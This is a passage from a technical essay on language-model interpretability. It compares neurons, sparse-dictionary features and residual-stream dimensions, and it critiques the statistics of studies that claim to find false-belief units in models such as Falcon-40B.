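A cell's threshold has a similar effect, because a cell fires only if its inputs add up to a high enough total. For example, two cells might both have a threshold of 0.5. If their totals are 1 and −1, the first fires and the second doesn't. If both cells received the sum of the two totals, which is 0, neither would fire. So it matters which inputs reach which cell, just as it matters which weighted sum enters which ReLU.

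An MLP neuron resembles a biological neuron only in some ways. It produces one number per token and has no spikes, refractory period or location in a tissue. Its output weights can raise some coordinates of the residual stream and lower others, while a cortical cell usually either excites or inhibits all the cells it connects to.

The gated neurons in Llama-type models are even less like cells. Each one computes two weighted sums, passes one of them, the gate, through a smooth curve called the SiLU, and multiplies the result by the other sum. With a gate of 3, the neuron's activation is about 5.7 if the other sum is 2 and about −5.7 if it is −2. With a gate of −3, the activation is close to zero in both cases. The neuron therefore has a silent state and two active states of opposite sign, whereas a firing rate cannot be negative. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and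 Piotrowski (2026) show that the two active states respond to nearly perpendicular input directions, and they count each gated neuron as two features.

### Why neurons did badly in earlier comparisons

A privileged basis need not align with interpretable features, and early evidence suggested that the basis of MLP neurons did not. Bricken and colleagues' rater found SAE features much more interpretable than neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the features easier to interpret on average. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

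These tests concern what a unit responds to, while another kind counts how many units a model needs for a task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier studies of this second kind underrated neurons for two reasons.

First, earlier comparisons measured the MLP block's outputs, the *d* numbers that come after $W_{\text{out}}$ and enter the stream. Rotating the stream mixes these numbers just as it mixes the stream's own coordinates. Arora and colleagues instead measured the MLP activations, which come before $W_{\text{out}}$ and are the actual neurons.

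The second reason is how researchers estimated each unit's importance. Many used Integrated Gradients, which compares two inputs, such as the singular and plural versions of a sentence. It moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one input to its value on the other, averages the gradient of the model's answer along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. The method needs several passes through the model and can be imprecise in deep networks.

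Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass. While computing the gradient, RelP treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and the curved part of the SiLU as constants. What remains is linear, apart from the multiplication in each gated neuron. A unit's importance is then

$$\text{Attr}(v) = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

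where $\Delta v$ is the change in its activation and $m$ measures the model's preference for the right answer. The multiplication needs a correction. For a product of 3 and 2, the gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor, so the two contributions are 3 × 2 and 2 × 3. They add up to 12, although the product is 6, and RelP therefore halves the gradient there. These simplifications serve only to choose the units. Arora and colleagues tested the chosen units in the unmodified model.

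### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

The main test used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which a model should continue with "have", not "has". It covered four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of examples for choosing units and 40 for testing them. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all.

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a behaviour. To test one, the researchers fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

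$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the preference of the intact model, $m(C)$ the preference with only the circuit working normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference with every unit fixed. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, completeness, fixing the circuit's units and leaving the others alone. A perfect circuit scores 0 on this test because nothing outside it can perform the task.

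Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, even with Integrated Gradients. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activations have a privileged basis. RelP then closed the remaining gap between MLP activations and SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. (The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two.) Activations also had a large advantage over outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

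If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs. An SAE never reconstructs the model's activations exactly, and the researchers allowed its circuits to include the leftover error as an extra unit. Neurons leave no such error because they are the model's own activations. However, the result covers only one grammatical ability, tested on simple sentence templates, and choosing between "have" and "has" is a much narrower task than working out where Tom thinks the jar is.

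### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. An earlier study of another model had found a separate group of learned features for each part of this process.

In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP picked out 257 neurons for this question. The researchers selected the 23 with the most meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the earlier study's categories, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for naming a capital. They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for example, the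 model named the capital of another state.

They also steered one neuron from layer 23 across 50 questions of this type, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. In most cases, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

The steering shows that the neurons affect the answer in the expected way, which selectivity alone could not establish. But the clear explanation covers only 23 of the 257 neurons with high importance scores, and people chose those 23 partly because their descriptions made sense.

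### Important neurons with several meanings

A neuron can be important to a task and still be polysemantic. The circuit test measures how one behaviour changes when researchers fix the activations of certain neurons, but not what those neurons do in other texts. Arora and colleagues list automatically generated descriptions of the neurons in their circuits, based on the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, and some of these descriptions fit the task poorly.

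| Layer and neuron | Role in the task | Responses in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 19, no. 725 | Subject-verb agreement | Chemical production processes; with the opposite sign, French verb forms such as "pourrait" |
| 30, no. 13476 | Subject-verb agreement | The end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino"; with the opposite sign, plural forms in other languages |
| 24, no. 8034 | Addition, when the sum's tens digit is 6 | History connected with Lyndon B. Johnson |
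| 28, no. 10436 | Addition, when the sum's last digit is 7 | Years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents |

In several of these odd combinations, the parts are related. "Chen and Sandino" is a plural subject, Johnson was president in the 1960s, and both example years end in 7. The last neuron may promote the digit 7 wherever it belongs. The first neuron's combination has no obvious link, and a researcher who tested it only on agreement sentences would have no reason to suspect its connection with chemistry.

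How interpretable a neuron appears also depends on how strongly it activates. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a rater could recognize a unit's pattern from examples. They compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from a neuron's strongest activations, but clearly worse when the examples came from the whole range. A neuron may thus have one clear meaning when it is very active and several when it is moderately active.

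The same study also supports using neurons, because many learned features across 13 published transcoders turned out to be individual MLP neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these features made up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Sparse dictionaries and neurons are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical feature of this kind was active only about a third as often as its neuron, which is consistent with the transcoder keeping only the neuron's clearest responses.

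Neurons did much worse on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases, and checked the example that activated the best unit most strongly. The best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Yet classifiers based on neurons separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly. A unit can therefore score well on a fixed set of examples without representing the intended concept, so any study that selects units with a small set of stories may select the wrong ones.

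A short exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, found that most neurons had diffuse responses, but the most influential ones tended to have sharper peaks and were easier to interpret. Changing the 100 neurons with the highest estimated influence moved the model's preference between two answers by 11 points, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. One polysemantic neuron still had a recognizable role, favouring specific names over generic words such as "the", but only while its activation stayed within a narrow band.

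### Training a model to have meaningful coordinates

Developers can also change training so that coordinates are more likely to be meaningful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

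This breaks the rotation symmetry of the residual stream, which ordinary training leaves intact. In the false-belief and apples example, rotation doubled the number of nonzero input weights for the neuron that detects false beliefs. A model limited to a few nonzero weights cannot spare the extra weights, so it does best when each concept occupies few coordinates.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices about code. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it, holding everything else at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

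One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one MLP neuron is active on both kinds of mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

The clearest example of a meaningful residual-stream dimension comes from another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The correct choice depends on whether the list is inside another list. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and stores the result in dimension 1,249 of the stream, which therefore represents nesting depth. Because the signal is an average, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute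 it and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. For a given total size, sparser weights make predictions worse. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some units remained polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

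*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication on small models trained on simple stories, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also finds a problem with the pruning. The same pruning could "solve" a nonsense task, in which the model should follow a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". About 30 units gave more than 95% accuracy, although the original model had no reason to learn this rule. Some units also changed roles. One was active on male names in the full model and on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model.

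The replication replaced removed units with zero rather than with their average, which may have made the problem worse. Its criticism applies more to the extracted circuits than to the training method. The mistake on long lists is good evidence because it occurred in the unpruned model. The problem probably affects the circuits of Arora and colleagues less, because they ranked neurons by estimated importance instead of searching for the best-scoring combination. However, a commenter on the replication suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons has a similar flaw.

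A residual-stream dimension can have a clear meaning in a model trained with sparse weights. This result may not apply to the dimensions in Falcon-40B or LLaMA, which were trained without this constraint.

### Belief-selective MLP neurons

No published study appears to have compared how individual MLP neurons respond to matched true-belief and false-belief stories. Jamali et al., AlKhamissi et al. and Tsvilodub et al. all tested residual-stream dimensions. Han et al. studied MLP neurons, but only to see which ones different tasks share.

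Studies of related abilities show that such a test is feasible. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for MLP neurons that are more active in texts with strong narrative qualities, including characters who act and respond to events. The search found 4,157 such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.9% of the total. Ablating them harmed the model's predictions more on texts that people had rated as more narrative (a correlation of 0.65), while ablating random sets of the same size produced almost no correlation (0.01).

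Emotion is closer to belief because both are mental states. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) found that zeroing the two to four most emotion-related MLP neurons in each layer sharply reduced the model's internal signal for the emotion, and that zeroing up to 128 had little further effect. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar search in models that process speech, with randomly chosen neurons as a control.

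Researchers could repeat the 2023 belief study on MLP neurons with few changes. They could give Falcon-40B the same stories and record each layer's MLP neurons instead of the residual stream. In gated models such as LLaMA, they would have to test positive and negative activations separately. The photograph stories from the human study would be a useful control. Any neurons they found would have the same activations after any rotation of the stream, and their output weights would give a first indication of which answers they promote. If they found none, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model could still represent false beliefs through a combination of many neurons that each respond only weakly.

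## Do the selected belief units exceed chance?

In any search through thousands of units, whether cells, residual-stream dimensions or MLP neurons, some will seem to respond to false beliefs just by chance. To interpret the 49 cells and the roughly 516 dimensions, we need to know how many would have passed if no unit had anything to do with belief. That number is easy to estimate for the cells but much harder for the dimensions, partly because the stories come in nearly identical pairs.

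### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

A test at p < 0.05 has a 5% chance of passing when there is no real effect. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. With thousands of tests, at least one false positive is practically certain. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) gave the best-known demonstration that running many tests produces false positives, in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. Researchers divide a scan into small blocks called voxels and test each one for activity. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance. At this threshold,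 counting only groups of at least three voxels, the scan showed one active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

Corrections for multiple comparisons control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The simplest way to limit it to 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 8,192 dimensions, the threshold becomes about 0.000006.

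The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m}.$$

The first $k$ results then pass. This is less strict than Bonferroni because the threshold loosens as more results pass. Bennett and colleagues applied both kinds of correction to the salmon data, and no active voxels remained, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

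### The count of belief cells

In 2021, Jamali and colleagues tested 212 cells at a threshold of 0.025. They corrected for making two comparisons per cell (true against false beliefs, and accurate against outdated photographs) but not for the number of cells. About 5 cells should have passed by chance (212 × 0.025 = 5.3), and 49 did. The false discovery rate is therefore about 11% (5.3 / 49), so probably only a few of the 49 are false positives. The result doesn't depend on the choice of test, since a t-test selected 47 cells and a rank test 45 at the same threshold.

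A possible weakness is that the cells are not independent, since those recorded together share, for example, the patient's alertness and any movement of the electrodes. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found pseudoreplication, the treatment of dependent observations as independent, in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Dependence between cells would not change the expected number of false positives, but it would make an unusually high count more likely.

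The cells came from 17 recording sessions, with about 12 cells in each. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the cells in a session passed or failed together, with a 2.5% chance of passing. A count of 49 would then require at least four of the 17 sessions to pass, which has a probability of about 0.0007. Real cells are much less dependent than this, and the share of selective cells was fairly similar across patients, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the count.

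### Circular selection

The count of selected units can be valid even when other results for the same units are inflated. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) describes how this happens when researchers select units and then measure the effect in the same data. Every measurement contains both signal and noise. Units whose noise happens to favour the hypothesis are more likely to be selected, and the same noise then makes the effect look larger than it is.

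They demonstrated this with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task, people judged whether the object was animate, and in another whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels that differed between any two conditions, using all the data. Then they trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. It identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy. But it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

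Splitting the data for the classifier hadn't helped because voxel selection had already used both halves. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object, so only the object result was real. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008, although they thought many of these papers' main claims would survive.

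The error also occurs in work on single cells. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons that show no overall change after a treatment. If researchers group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the quiet ones seem to become more active and the active ones less so. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron that was unusually quiet in one measurement will probably be closer to its average in the next.

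The 78% accuracy of the 49 belief cells has the same problem. Jamali and colleagues chose the cells by how well they separated true from false beliefs, then measured how well the chosen cells separated them together. They tested the combined classifier on held-out trials, but they do not report choosing the cells on separate trials.

A rough calculation shows how large the inflation could be. Suppose five cells with no relation to belief pass by chance, with 30 trials of each type. To pass, each cell's average firing rate would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations between the two types. Together, the five cells would separate the types by 0.6 × √5, or about 1.35 standard deviations. A classifier could then reach about 75% accuracy on the trials used to select the cells, but it would perform at chance on new trials.

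In the control experiments, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78% on beliefs to 50% on photographs, which Jamali and colleagues took as evidence that the cells are specific to beliefs. Cells selected by luck would show the same drop, because their luck would not carry over to the photograph trials. Luck cannot explain most of the 49 cells, so the drop is still informative. But the true accuracy on beliefs is probably below 78%, which would make the gap smaller than it looks. Choosing the cells on half of the belief trials and testing them on the other half would show how much smaller.

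The 2023 study has a similar problem. In layer 25 of Falcon-40B, the selected dimensions differed between trial types by 0.60 standard deviations on trials the classifier got right and by 0.25 on trials it got wrong. With 38 trials of each type, a dimension must differ by about 0.45 to be selected, and dimensions selected by chance would average about 0.54. The reported values fall on either side of 0.54, so their size is not evidence of a real effect.

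Localizers always select a fixed share of units, so the number selected is not evidence that any of them respond to the ability being tested. The theory-of-mind localizer that AlKhamissi and colleagues used has only ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. Even if no unit in a model responded to theory of mind, the average activations of the top 1% of units would differ between the two sets by more than 1.1 standard deviations by chance. However, the researchers' ablation tests are not circular, because they measured the models' performance on different stories.

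### The count of responsive dimensions

At the 0.05 threshold that Jamali and colleagues used in 2023, about 410 of Falcon-40B's 8,192 dimensions should pass by chance in each layer. In layer 25, about 516 (6.3%) passed, only about 106 more than expected by chance. By this simple estimate, the false discovery rate is 410 / 516, or 79%, compared with 11% for the cells.

Jamali and colleagues describe no correction for multiple comparisons. With the Benjamini–Hochberg method, all 516 dimensions would pass at a false discovery rate of 5% only if each had a p-value of 0.003 or less. They also chose layer 25 because it had the highest share of responsive dimensions. That search covered about half a million tests across the input and all 60 layers.

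Whether 516 is a significant excess depends on how strongly the dimensions are correlated, which nobody has reported. They all come from the same 76 trials, and many rise and fall together. If they were independent, 516 would still be a significant excess, because the count would vary by only about 20 between experiments and the best of 60 independent layers would typically have about 456. If all 8,192 followed a single fluctuation, either all of them would pass or none would. The average would still be 410, but any one layer would have a count of 516 or more 5% of the time. Real layers are somewhere between these two cases.

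### Why 5% is the wrong baseline

Results from the early layers show that 5% is the wrong baseline. From the input to layer 8, about 3,700 of the nearly 74,000 tests should have passed by chance, but none did. This is because the trials come in pairs that share the same question and most of the words in their stories. A dimension therefore tends to have similar values in both trials of a pair, but the Mann–Whitney test treats all 76 trials as independent.

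To see the effect, suppose that a dimension has nothing to do with belief. Let its variance across trials be $\sigma^2$, let $r$ be the correlation between the two trials in a pair, and let $n$ be the number of pairs. Whatever the two trials share cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's, so the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}.$$

A test that ignores the pairs uses $2\sigma^2/n$, which is too large. Its test statistic therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r}$ instead of 1, and the false-positive rate is approximately

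$$2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The table applies this formula to a layer of Falcon-40B. These numbers are an illustration, because Jamali and colleagues did not report $r$.

| Correlation within pairs | False-positive rate | Dimensions expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 410 |
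| 0.25 | 2.4% | 194 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 46 |
| 0.75 | 0.009% | 1 |

Pseudoreplication usually produces too many false positives, but here it produces too few, because each pair contributes one trial to each group. This could strengthen the case for the responsive dimensions. If $r$ were 0.5 in layer 25, the 516 dimensions would be 11 times the number expected by chance.

But $r$ probably varies between layers. At the input, $r$ is close to 1, so almost no dimensions can pass. As attention blocks bring in information from the stories, $r$ falls and the false-positive rate rises towards 5%. Any difference between the two stories would have this effect, even one unrelated to belief. We should therefore expect chance alone to produce part of the pattern in the other results, where responsive dimensions are absent from early layers and increase in later ones.

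The same reasoning applies to model size. Small models averaged 0.6% responsive dimensions in their best layers, which is the chance rate at $r$ = 0.5. Large models averaged 3.9%, which is below the chance rate at $r$ = 0. If large models carry more of the story into the question, $r$ will be lower and more dimensions will pass by chance. Large models also have more layers from which to choose the best. Falcon-7B has 32, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, and Falcon-40B has 60.

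The t-test comparing large and small models (p = 0.0004) treats the models as independent, although related models are likely to give similar results. Only six of the models had at least 12 billion parameters, and four of those were fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. This pseudoreplication makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

A low count could thus reflect a high correlation within pairs, and a high count could reflect dimensions that fluctuate together. Either count is hard to interpret without a baseline that preserves both kinds of dependence. The classifier that reached 81% accuracy in Falcon-40B is better evidence that the model distinguishes the two types of trial, because it did not depend on selected dimensions or a selected layer. But that result applies to the whole layer and does not identify any single dimension as a belief unit.

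### One direction and hundreds of dimensions

Even if a better baseline confirmed the excess, that would not show that the layer contains multiple separate belief units, because a single direction can make hundreds of dimensions pass the selection test.

Let belief shift the average stream by a vector of length $\delta$, and let $V$ be the stream's total variance across trials, added up over all its coordinates. If we rotate the axes at random, each axis receives a random part of the shift and about $1/d$ of the variance. We can then define

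$$k = \frac{n\delta^2}{2V},$$

where $n$ is the number of trials of each type. The width $d$ has cancelled out. Across the axes, the shift adds $k$ to the variance of the test statistic, which is 1 for independent trials. The share of axes that pass is therefore about

$$2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+k}}\right)\right).$$

The table shows what this would mean for a stream of width 8,192 with exactly one belief direction. It is again an illustration, not an analysis of Falcon-40B's activations.

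| $k$ | Share of axes that pass | Number of axes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 410 |
| 0.11 | 6.3% | 516 |
| 1 | 17% | 1,358 |
| 3 | 33% | 2,679 |

With 38 trials of each type, a $k$ of 0.11 requires a shift only 8% as large as the stream's typical fluctuation between trials. One weak direction would therefore be enough to produce the count in layer 25.

Because $k$ is proportional to the number of trials, the count also depends on the length of the experiment. With 380 trials of each type instead of 38, $k$ would be 1.1 and more than 1,400 axes would pass, even though the model would be the same and still have one belief direction. The number of selective cells also increases with the number of trials, because longer recordings reveal weaker responses. This is another reason not to compare the human share of 23% directly with the model's 6.3%.

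We can combine the effects of pairing and rotation by replacing $1+k$ with $1-r+k$. A share of 6.3% is then consistent with $r = 0$ and $k = 0.11$, but also with $r = 0.5$ and $k = 0.61$. We can't distinguish these cases from the count alone, even though the belief shift is more than twice as large in the second.

A high count of responsive dimensions is not evidence that the stored axes are meaningful. If the belief direction coincided with one stored axis, that axis would respond strongly and the others would pass only by chance. If a random rotation then spread the direction over all the axes, many would respond weakly. So, other things being equal, a model with a true "belief dimension" would have fewer responsive dimensions than one whose belief direction is spread over all of them.

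### Other differences between the stories

If the number of selected dimensions exceeded chance, that would show that they distinguish the two groups of stories, but not that they respond to belief. The examples that Jamali and colleagues published from the 2023 study differ in more than belief.

| Story | False-belief version | True-belief version |
|---|---|---|
| Jewelry box | Mary puts fish in the box while her son isn't looking | Mary puts jewelry in the box and her son sees it |
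| Apple | Ned leaves and is "unaware" that the wind blows the apple down | Ned sees the wind blow the apple down |
| Wallet | Charles's wallet falls off the counter | Nobody touches Charles's wallet |

In the wallet story, something happens in only one version. In the jewelry story, the false-belief version has a strange detail, a fish in a jewelry box. Ned's story is better matched because the apple falls in both versions, but the word "unaware" appears in only one. The right answer also changes, because Ned thinks the apple is on the tree in the false-belief version and on the ground in the true-belief version. A dimension that responds to the expected answer could therefore help separate the two groups.

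None of these differences appears in all three pairs, but a dimension that responds to one of them could still pass, because the test allows a lot of overlap between the groups. One dimension could pass by responding to unexpected events, if these are more common in the false-belief stories, and another by responding to whether someone sees what happens.

The word-shuffling control shows that vocabulary can't explain the whole result. A shuffled version of Ned's false-belief story still contains "unaware", so a dimension that responded only to that word should still pass. But in large models, fewer dimensions passed with shuffled stories than with intact ones.

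But shuffling the wallet story also makes it unclear that the wallet fell, or that Charles left it on the counter and came back. A dimension that responds to falling objects would stop passing the test, just like one that responds to false beliefs. The control shows that the dimensions' responses depend on the story being coherent, but not which part of the story they respond to.

Shuffling may also change the chance rate. If a model carries less of a jumbled story into the question, the two trials in a pair become more alike, so $r$ rises and fewer dimensions pass by chance. But the researchers shuffled each story separately, which makes the two stories in a pair less alike and could lower $r$. Comparing the two counts is therefore unreliable unless each has its own baseline.

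Jamali and colleagues also gave the models the questions without the stories, and average accuracy was 47%. This rules out clues in the wording of the questions as an explanation for the models' answers. This result is not relevant to the responsive dimensions, because the two trials in a pair have the same question.

The photograph and window stories in the human study are stronger controls because each one changes something specific. In that study, the cells selective for beliefs and the cells selective for photographs overlapped no more than expected by chance. The overlap could be much larger in a language model, and the 2023 study's results don't show whether it is. Many of Falcon-40B's 516 selected dimensions could respond to any mismatch between past and present.

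### Tests that would repair the design

The most important missing test is to randomly swap the "true belief" and "false belief" labels within pairs, with a 50% chance of a swap for each of the 38 pairs. We then repeat the whole analysis and record the highest share of responsive dimensions in any layer. Doing this many times shows how high that share would get if the labels meant nothing. The swaps leave the activations unchanged, so they preserve the similarity within pairs and the dependence between dimensions and layers.

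If $B$ is the number of repetitions, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of repetitions with a share of at least 6.3\%}}{B+1}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula for comparing any result with a set of artificial baselines. If four of 999 repetitions reached 6.3%, the p-value would be 0.005. The test needs only the recorded activations, not another run of the model. It would show whether the labels matter, but not whether belief is the reason.

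Researchers could avoid the circularity by choosing the layer and the dimensions on 19 pairs and testing them on the other 19, for example with a test that compares the two trials in each pair. If 516 dimensions passed the first step by luck and the second step had a 5% false-positive rate, about 13 would pass again in the same direction. A much higher number would be good evidence that the dimensions respond reliably. Bennett and colleagues note that the threshold for the first step can be lenient if the second uses independent data. To make full use of a small set of stories, researchers can repeat the split many times, as long as they choose the dimensions again each time.

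Randomly rotating the layer's activations tests whether the stored axes matter. A better measure than the number of responsive axes is how much of the difference between true and false beliefs falls on the few strongest axes, compared with the same quantity under many random rotations. The number of responsive axes is a poor measure because it can fall when that difference aligns with the stored axes.

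**Running the analysis on models with random weights** would show how much of the result depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tried this with BERT by training simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Classifiers for every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. An untrained network still passes on a good deal of information about its input words, which a classifier can use.

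For belief, average classification accuracy fell to 55% when the text was shuffled, which suggests that words alone contribute little. However, that average comes from trained models given shuffled text. Giving the intact stories to copies of Falcon-40B with random weights would directly test how much training contributes.

Better stories are the only way to find out what the dimensions respond to. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses much simpler texts that avoid several of the problems above. In one version, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is red. The text always names two colours, so a model can't succeed by repeating the only colour it has read. The order of the clauses is random, so repeating the last colour doesn't work either.

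These precautions made a difference. In another task, two characters paint a cup and an observer sees only one of them. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the observer's belief with 87% accuracy, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter the observer saw came first or last, so it was relying partly on word order. In another test, about what one person thinks another believes, a three-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text named one colour and 28% when it named two.

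Steele and colleagues also searched for directions inside the models on one set of examples, tested them on another, and compared them with random subspaces. They acknowledge that their texts are short and formulaic, so the results may not extend to richer stories. But the approach would work with the stories from the belief studies. Researchers could match the two versions of each story for events, surprise and words such as "unaware", and randomize the order of the possible answers. They could also give the models the photograph and window stories that Jamali and colleagues wrote for their patients.

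## Do the selected units do causal work?

A unit can respond reliably to false beliefs and still have no effect on the model's answers. Suppose one dimension of the residual stream is 2 in false-belief stories and 0 in all others, but every later weight matrix multiplies it by zero. The dimension would pass any test of selectivity, but changing its value could not change the model's answers.

To find out whether a model uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit's value and see whether the model's answers change. Ablation is the simplest way to do this. If ablating the selected units lowers accuracy on belief questions more than ablating comparable units does, the model's accuracy depended on something in the selected units. In the residual stream, however, it is often unclear what that was.

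### What zeroing a coordinate removes

A coordinate of the stream usually contains a small part of many features, and setting it to zero removes all of those parts at once. In the rotated version of the false-belief and apples model, the neuron that detects false beliefs has input weights (0.71, 0.71). If we add a neuron that detects apples, with input weights (−0.71, 0.71), setting the first coordinate to zero removes part of both features.

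| Story | Stream before | Stream after | Belief neuron's sum | Apple neuron's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, no apples | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, still 0 | 0, still 0 |
| False belief, no apples | (1.41, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | 2, now 1 | 0, now 1 |
| True belief, apples | (−1.41, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | 0, now 1 | 2, now 1 |
| False belief, apples | (0, 2.83) | (0, 2.83) | 2, still 2 | 2, still 2 |

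The two middle stories now have the same stream vector, so no later block can distinguish the story with a false belief from the one with an apple. A researcher would take the first coordinate for a belief unit after testing only belief questions, or for an apple unit after testing only questions about fruit.

Ablating a direction avoids this problem. For a direction $v$ of length 1, we subtract the part of the stream that lies along it:

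$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v.$$

With $v$ = (0.71, 0.71), the belief neuron's sum becomes 0 for every story, and the apple neuron's sums stay as they were.

In a stream with thousands of dimensions, ablating a few coordinates may also leave most of the intended feature in place. Suppose a model of width 4,096 represents false belief along one randomly oriented direction, and a localizer correctly picks the 1% of coordinates that increase most along it. These 41 coordinates contain only about 7% of the direction's squared length, so zeroing them weakens the signal by only that much. Repeating this in other layers removes more only if the selected coordinates differ between layers. An ablation could therefore fail to lower accuracy even if the model relied entirely on this direction.

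### Abnormal values and outlier dimensions

An MLP neuron with a GELU outputs a value close to zero when inactive, but a residual stream coordinate may never be near zero in normal use. If a coordinate averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations from its average. Later blocks then receive vectors unlike any in training, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

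*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares zeroing with two less disruptive methods. Mean ablation sets a unit to its average value over many texts. This removes the unit's variation but keeps its usual level, though the resulting combination of values can still be abnormal. Activation patching replaces the unit's value on one text with its value on another, such as the matching true-belief story, so each inserted value is one the model produces on a real text.

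Zeroing does the most harm in outlier dimensions, the few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. In the earlier example with 1,279 ordinary coordinates and one of 20, the large coordinate makes up almost a quarter of the vector's squared length. Zeroing it makes RMSNorm divide by a smaller number, so every other coordinate comes out about 15% larger. This changes the whole input to the next block, whatever the zeroed coordinate represented.

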